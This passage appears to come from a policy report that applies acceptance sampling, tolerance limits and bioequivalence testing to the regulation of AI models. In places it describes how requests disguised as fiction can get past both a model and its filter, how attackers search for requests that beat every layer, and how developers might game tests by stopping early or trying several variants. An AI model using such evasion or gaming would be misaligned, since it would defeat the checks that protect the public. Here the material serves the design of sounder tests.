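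Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, took this idea to its limit with a test that allows a decision after every item. The paper first circulated as a restricted wartime research report. Wald's test tracks the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the results so far would be from a bad product than from a good one.

For the regulator's example, the score compares a failure rate of 1% with one of 0.1%. It starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 10, because a failure is ten times as likely from the bad model. Each success multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. The regulator rejects the model if the score rises to

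(1 − consumer's risk) / producer's risk = 0.90 / 0.05 = 18

and accepts it if the score falls to

consumer's risk / (1 − producer's risk) = 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.105

A model with no failures passes after 249 trials, when its score reaches the lower boundary. One failure multiplies the score by ten, so a model with one failure needs about 505 trials in total to pass. A second failure within the first 191 trials pushes the score above 18, and the model fails.

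Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with equally low error risks needs fewer trials on average at either of the two failure rates. At rates in between, the score can take many trials to reach a boundary, so testers often set a maximum number of trials. They also have to choose the boundaries before they start. A developer that watched the results and stopped whenever they looked good would be much more likely to pass a bad model than calculated.

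### Deming's objection

The statistician W. Edwards Deming was the best-known critic of acceptance sampling. One of his arguments used a theorem that Alexander Mood published in 1943. The theorem shows that if a process is steady, so that every item has the same known chance of being defective, a sample gives no information about the rest of the lot.

If each item a factory makes has a 0.5% chance of being defective, independently of the others, the 531-trial plan would accept about half of the factory's lots and reject the rest. The untested items would be 0.5% defective on average in both groups, because luck alone would decide which samples had three failures. The buyer would send back about half the lots without getting better quality in the ones it kept. Deming concluded that manufacturers should improve the process instead of sorting its output.

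The argument is correct for a steady process, but many buyers don't buy from one. Suppose half of the lots are 0.1% defective and half are 1% defective. The same plan accepts 98% of the good lots and 10% of the bad ones, and the average defect rate in the goods the buyer keeps falls from 0.55% to about 0.18%. Richter and Lorber make a related point about the Pentagon, which buys large quantities from many suppliers, can't manage all their factories, and needs a cheap and uniform way to check deliveries. Deming seems to have accepted some uses of the method, since *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan* (1969) lists acceptance sampling, "where appropriate", among the uses of statistics.

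An AI regulator is like a buyer whose lots vary in quality. It doesn't know a new model's failure rate in advance, and the last model's rate may be a poor guide, so it can learn something from a sample of the new model's answers.

Another of Deming's objections is more serious for AI. *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975) separates two kinds of statistical study. An *enumerative* study describes a fixed collection of things, such as a shipload of ore that a buyer wants to price. An *analytic* study supports a decision about future performance, such as which drug to give to next year's patients. Assaying the entire shipload would settle its value, apart from errors in the assay, but treating every patient in a hospital would not prove how the drug will work on later patients.

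Statisticians can make the sampling error of an enumerative study as small as they like by taking a larger sample. In an analytic study, Deming wrote, they can't calculate the risk of a wrong decision, because nobody has data on future conditions. He quoted a letter from a large airline saying that nine of its aircraft would have 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before they entered service. Those tests could not have covered every condition the aircraft would later meet. After that letter, Deming made the engineers on each project specify the range of stresses in advance, and told them the results would hold only within that range.

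Releasing an AI model is a decision about future use, so Deming would have called the supporting study analytic. The 10% consumer's risk in the 531-trial plan is correct for requests like those in the test, but it doesn't include the risk that users will make kinds of requests nobody tried. Following Deming's practice, a regulator could make testers list the languages, tools and attack methods a test covers, and limit any safety claim to those conditions.

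### What carries over to AI models

The same mathematics applies to AI tests with little change if each request is treated like one fuse. The lot is then all the requests the model will receive, and the binomial formula works well because the supply of possible requests is effectively unlimited. A regulator can choose an AQL and an RQL, set the two risks, calculate a sampling plan, and publish its operating characteristic curve. US rules for inspecting food containers, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, include such a curve for every sampling plan, so anyone can see how often a bad lot would pass. With a similar curve for an AI test, developers and the public could debate the actual risks instead of the number of trials.

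The military standard also grades defects by severity. A *critical* defect is one likely to endanger people or stop a major weapon from working. Inspectors can set a separate AQL for each group of defects, and an AI regulator could likewise set a much lower limit for help with weapons than for rude or mildly inappropriate answers. The regulator would need its own tables for the strictest limits, because the standard covers only AQLs of 0.01% or higher and warns against applying it to defects measured in parts per million.

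A failure rate means something different for users of a released model than for buyers of fuses. If 1% of 10,000 fuses are bad, 100 buyers have a bad fuse, which the shop can replace. A released model is one design copied to everyone, so every copy has the same flaws, and testing a second copy adds no more information than sending further requests to the first. If one person finds a request that reliably draws out dangerous instructions, others can send it to their own copies. The 1% of failures may therefore occur mostly among people who are looking for them.

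The regulator also has no equivalent of Dodge and Romig's fallback, in which inspectors checked every item in a rejected lot and replaced the bad ones. Nobody can try every possible request. The developer of a rejected model has to retrain it or add safeguards, and then the regulator has a new product to test.

Customary risks make more sense for a buyer who judges hundreds of lots a year, because a few bad lots are a small part of the total and the buyer soon learns which suppliers to avoid. A regulator might judge only a handful of frontier models in a year, and one wrong acceptance could expose every user of that model at once. Switching rules are also much less useful with so few models. A regulator could still set a harder test for a developer whose last model had failed, which would give the company a reason to check its models carefully before submitting them. But a developer that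 released a model every few months would need more than a year to get the five acceptances in a row required to return to the normal test, and each of the five would be a different model. The military standard advises inspectors who have a single isolated lot to consult the operating characteristic curve and choose a plan that gives enough protection by itself. A regulator should choose the test for each new model in the same way.

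## Tolerance intervals in aircraft and nuclear regulation

Acceptance sampling treats every item as either good or bad. Many tests instead produce a measurement, such as the stress at which a metal bar breaks, and recording only a pass or a fail discards how close each bar came to the limit. Aircraft and nuclear regulators keep the measurements and use them to set a *tolerance interval*, a range that contains at least a stated share of a population (the interval's *coverage*) with a stated confidence.

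A confidence interval usually describes a single quantity, such as an average. Suppose an engineer breaks 100 metal bars and finds an average strength of 500 megapascals, with a standard deviation of 20. If the strengths follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 496 to 504. An aircraft designer cares more about how weak an individual bar might be. From the same data, the designer can be 95% confident that at least 99% of bars are stronger than about 446, a figure called a tolerance limit. Breaking 10,000 bars would shrink the confidence interval almost to a point, but the tolerance limit would rise only to about 453, because individual bars vary in strength.

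### Wilks's formula

The limit of 446 assumes that bar strengths follow a bell curve, an assumption most likely to be wrong for the weakest and strongest bars. In 1941 the Princeton mathematician Samuel Wilks published a method that works for any continuous distribution. According to *Wilks, Samuel Stanley* (2008), in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, he was responding to a need raised by Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who originated statistical quality control.

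The simplest version uses the largest of n random observations as an upper limit. Write β for the coverage and C for the confidence level, and let q be the value that a share β of the population falls below. Each observation has a probability β of falling below q. The largest observation is too low to serve as the limit only if all n observations fall below q, which has a probability of βⁿ. The regulator therefore needs

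1 − βⁿ ≥ C

This is the zero-failure formula with β in place of 1 − p, so it gives the same sample sizes. A limit with 95% coverage and 95% confidence, which engineers call a 95/95 limit (coverage first), needs 59 observations. A 90/95 limit needs 29 and a 99/95 limit needs 299. When low values are dangerous, as with strength, the smallest observation serves as a lower limit and the arithmetic is the same.

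If a regulator sets a limit in advance and passes a product only when all 59 results are below it, the regulator is running a zero-failure test for a tolerable failure rate of 5%. Keeping the measurements also shows how far below the limit the results were.

With more observations, the tester can use the second-largest value as the limit, so that one freak result no longer decides the outcome. The second-largest value is too low if no observation exceeds q or if exactly one does, and the chance of that is

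βⁿ + n(1 − β)βⁿ⁻¹

With 95% coverage and 93 observations, the two terms are 0.85% and 4.15%, which together are just within the 5% allowance for error. The second-largest of 93 values is therefore also a 95/95 limit, and it is usually less extreme than the largest of 59.

### The aircraft rule

US law sets two tolerance limits for the strength of materials in large passenger aircraft. Section 25.613 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Material strength properties and material design values*, requires manufacturers to run enough tests to establish design strengths statistically. If the failure of one part would destroy a component's structural integrity, manufacturers must show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of the material is as strong as the design assumes. If other parts would safely take up the load, they must show the same for at least 90% of the material, also with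 95% confidence. The rule for transport helicopters, *Material strength properties and design values*, makes the same distinction.

The rule requires higher coverage when the consequence of failure is more serious, at the same confidence level. Using Wilks's formula, a manufacturer would need 299 test pieces for a part with no backup and 29 for a part with one. The 1% is the share of parts that may be weaker than the design value, not the chance that a part will break in flight. A slightly weaker part still holds until the load approaches its actual strength.

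Before 1990, manufacturers had to use the "A" or "B" strength values printed in military handbooks unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved others. An amendment in 1990 replaced these values with required probabilities and confidence levels and left the statistical method open, according to the FAA's *Revised Requirement for Material Strength Properties and Design Values for Transport Airplanes* (2003). The required probabilities of 99% and 90% match the handbooks' A and B classes, so the agency seems to have adopted an existing engineering convention rather than calculated them from a tolerable number of crashes.

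The 1990 amendment also removed the FAA's power to approve other design values, so even a manufacturer that still used the handbook needed a special finding that its approach was equally safe. The FAA restored the power in 2003 and estimated that this would save at least $100,000 each time it certified a new aircraft. An AI regulator could avoid the same mistake by stating the coverage and confidence it wants and publishing a standard method it will accept without further argument.

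The FAA's guidance on complying with the rule, *Material Strength Properties and Material Design Values* (2003), recommends taking test pieces from the normal production process and allowing for extremes of temperature and moisture where these weaken a material, including the heat that a black runway radiates onto a wing flap. The equivalent for AI would be to test the version that users will get, with the tools and settings they will have.

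Manufacturers can use higher strength values in their designs if they practice what the rule calls "premium selection", which means testing a specimen of every individual item before using it. The nearest equivalent for AI is a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. Unlike a strength test, which measures the property that matters, a filter has to classify answers as dangerous or safe, and people can find ways around it.

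### The 95/95 practice for nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulators apply tolerance limits to loss-of-coolant accidents, which are too dangerous to stage in a working reactor. In these accidents, a pipe breaks, cooling water escapes and the fuel heats up. The emergency cooling system must keep the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Engineers simulate the accident repeatedly on a computer, drawing new random values each time for uncertain inputs such as the reactor's initial power. Each run is one trial, and the highest cladding temperature in 59 runs is a 95/95 limit. The plant meets the temperature criterion if that limit is below 2,200°F.

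The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of uncertain inputs (Kloos and Pointner, 2016, *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*). An analysis with 50 uncertain inputs needs the same 59 runs as one with five, which makes the method attractive for complicated systems.

US nuclear regulators at first required operators to use deliberately pessimistic calculations, under rules dating from 1974. A rule change in the Federal Register (1988) also allowed realistic simulations, provided that they showed a "high probability" of staying within the limits. One critic objected that the only purpose of the change was to save money and that there was nothing wrong with large safety margins. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replied that the old margins had suited a time of great uncertainty, and that later research had shown them to be larger than necessary.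 AI testing today is probably closer to the position of 1974, before experiments had shown how far regulators could trust the simulations.

In Regulatory Guide 1.157 (1989), the NRC accepted 95% as a high probability. It chose that figure "primarily for consistency with standard engineering practice" in calculations of heat and flow, where its staff had already accepted 95% for many other quantities. The figure is customary, like Dodge and Romig's 10% consumer's risk. The original version of the guide was still current when the NRC reviewed it in its *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* (2013).

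The guide asks for a 95% probability but does not require a confidence level. An engineer who can justify a normal distribution may set the limit two standard deviations above the average, at the 97.7th percentile. The margin above the 95th percentile allows for uncertainty about the distribution. Shockling's *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, a paper from the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, explains that US practice has come to interpret "high probability" as 95% probability with 95% confidence. Germany applies the same values.

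The 5% chance of overheating applies only after a major pipe break, and the NRC considered a large break so unlikely that the choice between the old and new methods had little effect on public risk. If such a break had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, the annual risk of overheating from one would be 1 in 2 million. Requests for dangerous help, by contrast, reach a popular AI model all the time. If a million arrived in a year, a 5% failure rate would mean 50,000 harmful answers. An AI regulator that copied the 95% figure would be taking it from a setting where the overall risk is low mainly because major breaks are rare.

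### How far 59 runs overshoot

The largest of 59 results usually lands well above the 95th percentile, because it has to reach that percentile in 95% of analyses. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) measured this effect at Idaho National Laboratory in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*. They compared Wilks's limits with a normal distribution, whose 95th percentile is known to be 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. With 59 runs, the limit averaged 2.313 standard deviations above the mean, which is close to the 99th percentile and overestimates the 95th by about 41%.

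Using more runs and a lower-ranked value reduces the overshoot. The last column of the table shows the effect on a product that easily meets the standard, with only 1% of its results above the regulator's limit.

| Runs | Value used as the 95/95 limit | Average overestimate found by Hallee and Metzroth | Chance that the product passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Largest | 41% | 55% |
| 93 | 2nd largest | 29% | 76% |
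| 124 | 3rd largest | 24% | 87% |
| 153 | 4th largest | 21% | 93% |
| 181 | 5th largest | 19% | 96% |

As in acceptance sampling, the extra runs mainly protect the producer. Hallee and Metzroth recommended 153 runs for their laboratory's own software because further runs would have brought only small improvements.

Shockling found the same pattern in simulated accidents. Shockling treated a database of about 2,700 simulations as the whole population, so the true 95th percentile was known to be 1,771°F, and drew 10,000 random samples of 59 runs and another 10,000 of 181. The 95/95 limit was on average 150°F too high with 59 runs and 70°F too high with 181. About 5% of the limits were too low at either size, but those from the larger samples were too low by a smaller amount. Shockling concludes that larger samples benefit both the regulator, who wants to avoid large underestimates, and the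 operator, who wants to avoid needlessly restrictive limits.

A high tolerance limit does little harm if it is still far below the danger point. *A Margin Based Approach to Determining Sample Sizes via Tolerance Bounds* (Newcomer and Freeland, 2013), a Sandia National Laboratories report, bases the choice of sample size on the margin between the two. For AI, 59 trials might be plenty for a model that scores far below a dangerous level, but a model close to that level would need more. As with Wald's boundaries, the developer would have to fix the number of trials and the rank in advance.

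### What testers could measure for AI

Wilks's formula suits AI tests that produce a score. Suppose a regulator wants to know how far a model could help novices plan a dangerous biological procedure. Testers could recruit 59 novices at random from a defined group and ask each to use the model to plan a harmless procedure that takes similar skills. Experts would mark the plans out of 100. If the best plan scored 62, the regulator could say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of people in that group would score 62 or less with the model's help. Each trial is one novice's whole attempt, so 59 trials could take months and cost far more than 59 prompts.

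That result would put a limit on what novices achieve with the model, but not on the *uplift*, the improvement the model causes. A novice can't fairly attempt the same task both with and without the model, because they would learn from the first attempt. Testers could instead match similar novices in pairs, give the model to one of each pair, and treat the difference between their scores as one trial. The largest difference in 59 pairs would be a 95/95 limit on the difference within a pair. It would probably exaggerate the model's greatest effects, because the paired novices would still differ somewhat in ability. Comparing the average scores of two groups would estimate the average uplift more precisely, but could miss a few novices whom the model helps a great deal.

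Testers could also run a model 59 times on one long hacking task and use its highest score as the limit, but the sample must match what the limit is meant to cover. In Shockling's example, an analysis meant to show that 95% of accidents in January would stay within the limits should use only the conditions possible in January. Similarly, 59 runs of one hacking task support a claim about future runs of that task, but a claim about hacking tasks in general would require a random sample of 59 different tasks.

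Shockling stresses that a 95/95 limit applies to the computer's predictions, not to the plant itself, and that engineers deliberately make their analyses pessimistic because the software never models the plant perfectly. Similarly, a harmless laboratory exercise stands in for weapons work, and testing more novices would not show how closely the two match.

Setting limits on several scores at once takes more trials. Reactor analysts have to limit both the temperature of the cladding and the amount of it that oxidises, which takes 93 runs if they use the largest value of each as its limit. An AI regulator that wanted limits on five dangerous skills would need 181 runs. If it only wanted to know whether a model crossed any of five fixed thresholds, each trial would again be pass or fail, and 59 trials without a failure would be enough.

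### The share outside the limit

A tolerance limit describes the covered share of the population and gives no information about how bad the rest is. For example, 95% of novices could score 62 or less with each of two models. The remaining 5% might score 65 using the first model but produce a complete and workable plan for a weapon using the second. A perfectly accurate limit would be 62 for both models.

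This matters less for metal, because the strengths of bars made to one specification tend to cluster, and most of the weakest 1% are only a little below the design value. Harm from AI can be much more uneven. If 100,000 novices used a model, the uncovered 5% would be 5,000 people, and one of them might do more damage than all the others combined. A regulator could raise the coverage to 99%, which would take 299 trials, but that would still leave 1,000 people outside the limit, so ruling out very rare disasters takes other kinds of evidence.

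### Safeguards that fail together

The lower standard for redundant aircraft parts seems to suit AI systems too, since companies often protect them in layers. The model may refuse a dangerous request, a separate filter may block the answer, and staff may suspend the account. A regulator could accept 90/95 from each layer of a service the company controls. It could demand 99/95 from a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the outer layers.

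That concession is tempting because it reduces the number of trials needed. If a model and a filter each miss 10% of dangerous requests, and they fail independently, both miss only 1%. Testers who assume independence could support the 10% figures with 29 clean trials on each layer, or 58 in total, instead of running the 299 needed to test the combined system directly against a 1% limit.

However, a request disguised as fiction may get past both the model and the filter for the same reason. Suppose each misses 10% of all dangerous requests, but the filter misses 60% of those that get past the model. Together they then miss 6%, six times the 1% expected if their failures were independent. Attackers make this worse because they keep looking for requests that get through every layer.

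Aircraft engineers face a similar problem, since two struts cut from one bad batch of metal may both be weak. The rule also allows the lower standard only if the remaining parts can safely carry the broken part's load. By analogy, a company that wanted credit for its filter would have to test it on requests that got past the model, or test all the layers together.

A German proposal for reactor safety analysis requires only nine simulation runs, but it relies on fuel rods behaving independently. German experts had questioned whether simulating one deliberately overheated fuel rod really gave the highest temperature in the reactor. Kloos and Pointner describe a proposal to simulate all of the 2,000 to 3,000 high-power rods instead. Doing so in 59 runs would have taken too much computing, so Germany's reactor safety commission proposed a slightly weaker criterion that allows one rod to exceed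 the temperature limit. Nine runs in which no rod exceeds the limit are enough to meet this criterion. They show with 95% confidence that no rods would overheat in at least 70% of accidents of the kind simulated. If the rods behave independently, it follows that no more than one would overheat in at least 95% of them.

The last step would fail if a single cause, such as a weak flow of cooling water, could overheat hundreds of rods together. Nine clean runs can't rule out that such a cause is present in up to 28% of accidents. In its guide, the NRC tells analysts to justify any assumption that their uncertainties are independent. An AI regulator could likewise ask a developer that multiplies the failure rates of its safeguards to justify treating them as independent, and require a test of the complete system if the developer can't.

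## Bioequivalence and the test against an accepted product

Drug regulators often compare a new product with one they have already accepted, rather than with a fixed limit as aircraft and reactor rules do. To sell a generic copy of a brand-name drug, a company has to show that the copy is *bioequivalent*, meaning that the body absorbs the drug from both products at nearly the same rate and to nearly the same extent. The company doesn't have to repeat the clinical trials that showed the original to be safe and effective. The EU's Code of Practice offers AI developers a similar shortcut.

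### From digoxin to the 1992 rule

Public concern about generic drugs grew in the early 1970s, after reports of poisoning by digoxin, a heart medicine. US doctors were prescribing generic digoxin more often, and a British company had changed its manufacturing process and accidentally increased the amount of drug its tablets delivered into the blood. Regulators learned that two tablets with the same dose of a drug can deliver different amounts of it into patients' blood (Schall and Endrenyi, 2010, *Bioequivalence*). They had to measure the drug in people's blood and decide how much difference to allow.

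That took about 20 years of research and argument. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance that set out the method still in general use. Healthy volunteers take both products, half starting with the generic and half with the brand, with a gap long enough for the first dose to leave the body. This allows the two products to be compared within the same person. Blood samples show the total exposure to the drug over time and the peak concentration, and the generic must match the brand on both.

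### Two one-sided tests

The FDA compares the two products by the ratio of their geometric means, which statisticians calculate by averaging the logarithms of the measurements. To pass, the generic needs a 90% confidence interval for this ratio that lies entirely between 80% and 125%.

Donald Schuirmann, an FDA statistician, proposed the two one-sided tests, the reasoning behind this rule. *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* (Tóthfalusi, Endrényi and Chow, 2014) explains them step by step. One test is whether the data rule out a generic that delivers 80% of the brand's exposure or less, and the other is whether they rule out one that delivers 125% or more. Each test allows a 5% chance of error, and the generic has to pass both.

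A 90% interval does both tests at once because it leaves 5% at each end. Suppose a generic delivers 125% of the brand's exposure. It can pass only if the upper end of its interval falls below 125%, which happens at most 5% of the time. The same 5% limit applies to a generic at 80%, which can pass only if the lower end of its interval is above 80%. No product can be both too strong and too weak, so the two risks don't add up to 10%, and the consumer's risk is 5%.

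The limits are symmetrical as ratios, although one is 20 points below 100% and the other is 25 above. If the generic delivers 80% of the brand's exposure, the brand delivers 1/0.80, or 125%, of the generic's. On a logarithmic scale, the limits are −0.223 and +0.223. This scale also suits the biology, since a person who clears a drug slowly will have higher exposure to both products in roughly the same proportion.

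### Why finding no difference is not enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that two products are the same and checks whether the data contradict this. A small or careless study will seldom detect a difference, even if one exists. Suppose 12 volunteers try a generic and the original drug, absorption varies by 50% from one dose to the next, and the two averages are exactly equal. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the averages still runs from about 70% to 142%, so the generic could be far too weak or far too strong. A regulator that accepted "no significant difference" as proof that the drugs were equivalent would reward companies for running poor studies.

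The equivalence test reverses the starting assumption, treating the products as different until the data show that any difference is small. A company with an imprecise result therefore fails, while one with a precise result can pass even when there is a small real difference. In one comparison of the antibiotic metronidazole, a generic delivered 108.7% of the brand's total exposure, with an interval from 106.1% to 111.5%. A significance test would have correctly found the two products different, but the FDA's rule permits a difference of that size.

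### Where the numbers come from

A footnote in the FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), a draft revision of its guidance, attributes the limits of 80% and 125% to "a clinical judgment" that products outside this range should be kept off the market. The footnote doesn't include a calculation of how many patients would be harmed at 75% or 85%. The FDA (2026) published the final version on 28 May.

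The minimum number of volunteers is also customary. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M13A Guideline on bioequivalence for immediate-release solid oral dosage forms* (2024), a set of questions and answers on international rules, explains the minimum of 12 people with usable data as "an established practice" among regulators. It also says that a study should generally have at least 80% power, so that an acceptable generic has at least a four in five chance of passing. In most cases the power requirement determines the size of the study, rather than the minimum of 12.

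The calculation depends on how much one person's exposure varies from dose to dose. In the standard two-period design, the interval extends on either side of the observed result, on the logarithmic scale, by

t × s × √(2/n)

where n is the number of volunteers, s is the standard deviation within one person, and t is a multiplier that allows for having estimated s from the data. For a drug that varies by 15%, s is 0.149. With 12 volunteers, t is 1.81 and the formula gives 0.110. If the generic's observed exposure is 95% of the brand's, the interval runs from about 85% to 106%, and the generic passes.

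For a drug that varies by 30%, s is 0.294. With the same 12 volunteers and the same observed result, the interval now runs from about 76% to 118%, and the generic fails. The company needs 40 volunteers to narrow the interval back to 85% to 106%.

| Variation from dose to dose | Volunteers needed if the generic truly delivers 95% | If it truly delivers 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 12 | 22 |
| 30% | 40 | 80 |

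These are the smallest evenly divided studies with at least 80% power. Doubling the variation more than triples the required size. Moving the true ratio from 95% to 90% roughly doubles the required size, because the product is closer to the limit. As in acceptance sampling, the extra volunteers mostly reduce the producer's risk, since the consumer's risk is 5% in every case.

### Tighter and looser limits

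One pair of limits doesn't suit every drug, because some have a *narrow therapeutic index*, meaning that a dose slightly too low doesn't work and one slightly too high is poisonous. Schall and Endrenyi report that European regulators planned to tighten the limits on total exposure for some of these drugs to between 90% and 111%. In its 2022 draft, the FDA required generics of such drugs to meet the usual limits and also pass a stricter test whose limits narrow as the brand's variation falls. The generic must also not vary much more than the brand.

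Other drugs vary so much that a study may need 100 volunteers or more. Under typical conditions, such a drug may fail a test against itself. When the brand's variation reaches about 30%, the FDA lets companies use limits that widen as the variation increases. Under the draft's formula, the limits for a drug that varies by 50% are about 66% and 152%. The observed ratio must still lie between 80% and 125%, and the study needs at least 24 volunteers.

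The final guidance brings together the methods for both kinds of drug, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes two guidances for industry on establishing bioequivalence*. Regulators are still drafting international rules for them, and FDA slides give June 2027 as the estimated date for a consultation version.

An AI regulator has good reason to copy the tighter limits, since some kinds of failure do far more damage than others. Copying the looser limits would be a mistake. Most highly variable drugs are safe over a wide range of doses, and patients who take the brand-name version already live with its variable effects. Erratic results from an AI test may only mean that the test is poor, and a developer shouldn't get a wider margin for using a poor test.

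### Generics already on the market

Hammami, De Padua and colleagues (2017), in *Generic-reference and generic-generic bioequivalence*, checked how the rule works in practice. They bought three generics of each of 14 common drugs from pharmacies in Riyadh and tested them against the brands in 700 volunteers. All 42 generics passed on total exposure, but four narrowly failed on peak concentration. The average generic differed from its brand by 3.2 percentage points in total exposure and 5.4 in peak concentration.

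Results for individual volunteers varied much more. In about 16% of the comparisons, a person's total exposure from the generic differed by more than 25% from their exposure from the brand, and in 32% their peak concentration differed by that much. It may therefore be unclear what the regulator's approval guarantees to a patient who switches products.

The usual reply is that the rule concerns averages, and that a person's absorption changes from day to day even with the same product. Hammami and colleagues had some evidence for this from a separate study that compared three of the brands with themselves. Between 25% and 45% of the individual peak concentrations differed by more than 25%. For two of the three drugs, the brand differed from itself more often than the generics differed from the brand. But the study couldn't fully separate the causes of the variation, and it included no drugs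 with a narrow therapeutic index.

Statisticians had already debated whether comparing averages was enough. In 1990 Sharon Anderson and Walter Hauck pointed out that two products could have the same average while some patients absorbed much more from the first and others much more from the second. The FDA adopted a test for equivalence within individuals in 2001, but dropped it two years later after critics doubted that it added anything. Schall and Endrenyi found no published case in which an approved generic had failed to work like its brand because of such differences. This is also a failure to find a difference, so it deserves some caution, but it is stronger evidence than usual because brand manufacturers have strong commercial reasons to find and publicise such cases.

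Averages give weaker protection for AI than for drugs. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 1% of test requests. One might fail on mild requests of many kinds, and the other only on requests about nerve agents. These failures wouldn't even out from day to day, because users could find the requests that work and repeat them. A regulator that compares models should therefore set a margin for each serious category of harm as well as for the total.

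### Safe reference models in the EU Code

The EU Code lets a company compare a new model with a *safe reference model*, separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons. Under the text by Samwald and colleagues, a reference must either have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have completed a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. The company must know the reference well, including its design and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

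The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, "within a negligible margin of error". The company must also know of no difference between the models, for example in their safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

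A company whose model qualifies doesn't have to arrange independent outside evaluations of that risk, or give outside evaluators free access to study it after release. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says the company may also not have to publish summaries of its safety documents. The company still has to justify the comparison to the AI Office. These exemptions save work on models that add little risk, but they remove the outsiders most likely to notice a mistake in the comparison.

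The safety of the reference model may also be poorly established. A brand-name drug has been through clinical trials, whereas an AI model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having completed the Code's full assessment. If nobody has measured how safe the reference model is, showing that a new model is equivalent to it is weak evidence that the new model is safe.

### What margin, and what measurements

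The Code doesn't define how large a "negligible" margin is. A company might take it to mean any difference that isn't statistically significant, which would repeat the mistake that bioequivalence rules were designed to prevent. Suppose the reference model answers 40 of 100 dangerous biology questions correctly and the new model answers 48. The difference isn't significant, but its 95% upper confidence bound is nearly 20 percentage points. With fewer questions, a significant difference would be even harder to find. The Code does call for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement error, which is a reason to reject that reading, but it gives no method for calculating one.

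A regulator could instead require the upper bound on the difference to be below a stated margin. With a margin of 5 points, a model exactly as capable as the reference would need about 1,190 questions to have an 80% chance of passing, if both models score around 40% and each question is an independent trial. Giving both models the same questions could reduce that number, much as drug companies need fewer volunteers when they give each person both products.

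Only an increase in danger matters here, so one of the two one-sided tests is enough. Statisticians call this a *non-inferiority* test. The FDA asks for one when a company makes a generic version of an opioid pill designed to be hard to abuse. The generic must be no easier to abuse than the original, and testers compare the two under increasingly challenging conditions. AI testers could do the same, starting with plain requests and moving on to skilled attackers with more time and better tools.

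Whether the margin is an absolute difference or a ratio matters most when failures are rare. If the reference model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of requests, a margin of half a percentage point would let the new model fail six times as often. A ratio of 125% would limit the new model to 0.125%, but confirming such a small difference would take an enormous number of trials. If neither model fails during testing, the observed ratio is undefined, and the regulator has to rely on an upper bound.

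At least three kinds of measurement seem necessary. Capability tests would show what the model can do for someone who gets past its safeguards, and attacks on the complete system would show how often attackers get past them. The testers should also run a version of the model without safeguards, to check that their methods can detect danger. The FDA makes a similar check when companies compare drugs such as skin creams by their effect on patients. Some patients receive a placebo, and both products must beat it. Without the placebo comparison, two useless creams could look equivalent. Two dangerous models could also look equivalent if the test is too easy to pass.

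None of this determines how large the margin should be. For drugs, doctors could at least draw on experience of how patients responded to different doses. For AI, regulators would need evidence of how much more harm people could do when a model's score rose by 5 or 10 points. Until that evidence exists, regulators should state that their choice of margin is a judgment.

Developers could also weaken the test by trying several variants. If a company tests five independent variants, each exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is about 23% instead of 5%. The European Medicines Agency's document says companies should consider a stricter test when a study counts as a success if any one of several products passes. An AI regulator would need to know how many variants a developer had tried.

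### Small losses that add up

Each generic is compared with the original brand, so a small difference in one generic isn't passed on to the next. Two generics at the opposite limits of 80% and 125% could differ by a factor of more than one and a half. Hammami and colleagues compared their generics with each other and found that such large differences were rare. On total exposure, 41 of 42 pairs passed the usual test, and the average difference was 2.5 percentage points.

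AI developers replace their models every few months. If they compared each model only with the last, small losses of safety could accumulate, even if every comparison were accurate. The table starts with a model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of requests.

| Successive models | Failure rate if each is 5% worse than the last | If each is 25% worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105% | 0.125% |
| 5 | 0.13% | 0.31% |
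| 10 | 0.16% | 0.93% |

With a margin of 25%, ten successive models could all pass while the failure rate rose ninefold. Real models would probably improve in some generations and get worse in others, but a developer under pressure to reduce refusals might use up most of the margin every time.

The Code gives some protection against this. A reference must have completed the full assessment unless it predates the Code, which suggests that a model exempted from part of the assessment can't become the next reference. The Code doesn't rule this out explicitly, and a regulator should. If a reference loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a serious flaw, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. The newer model could stay on sale in the meantime, unless the flaw showed that the newer model's own risks were unacceptable.

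Comparing every model with one fixed reference would stop the drift, but the reference has to remain available. Hammami and colleagues planned to study a fifteenth drug, enalapril, but had to leave it out because the brand was no longer sold in Saudi Arabia. AI companies retire old models too, so a regulator would need a working copy of the reference model with its original safeguards. The regulator should also set an absolute limit on the failure rate, so that no series of comparisons could lead it to accept a higher one.

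### When the new model can do more

Bioequivalence works because the generic and the brand contain the same active ingredient, so if the same amounts reach the blood, the effects should be the same. Tóthfalusi and colleagues explain that this reasoning is not enough for biological drugs, which are large proteins made by living cells. A copy can only be similar to the original, and a small difference might provoke an immune reaction. European regulators therefore ask for clinical trials of safety and effectiveness as well as blood measurements.

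A new AI model resembles its predecessor even less closely. Two models with the same score on a biology test may have learned different things and may respond differently to the same attack. The problem is greatest when the new model can do something the old one couldn't. If the old model can only answer questions and the new one can work alone on a computer for a day, the old model has no failure rate on day-long tasks to compare against, and adding more of the old questions wouldn't provide one.

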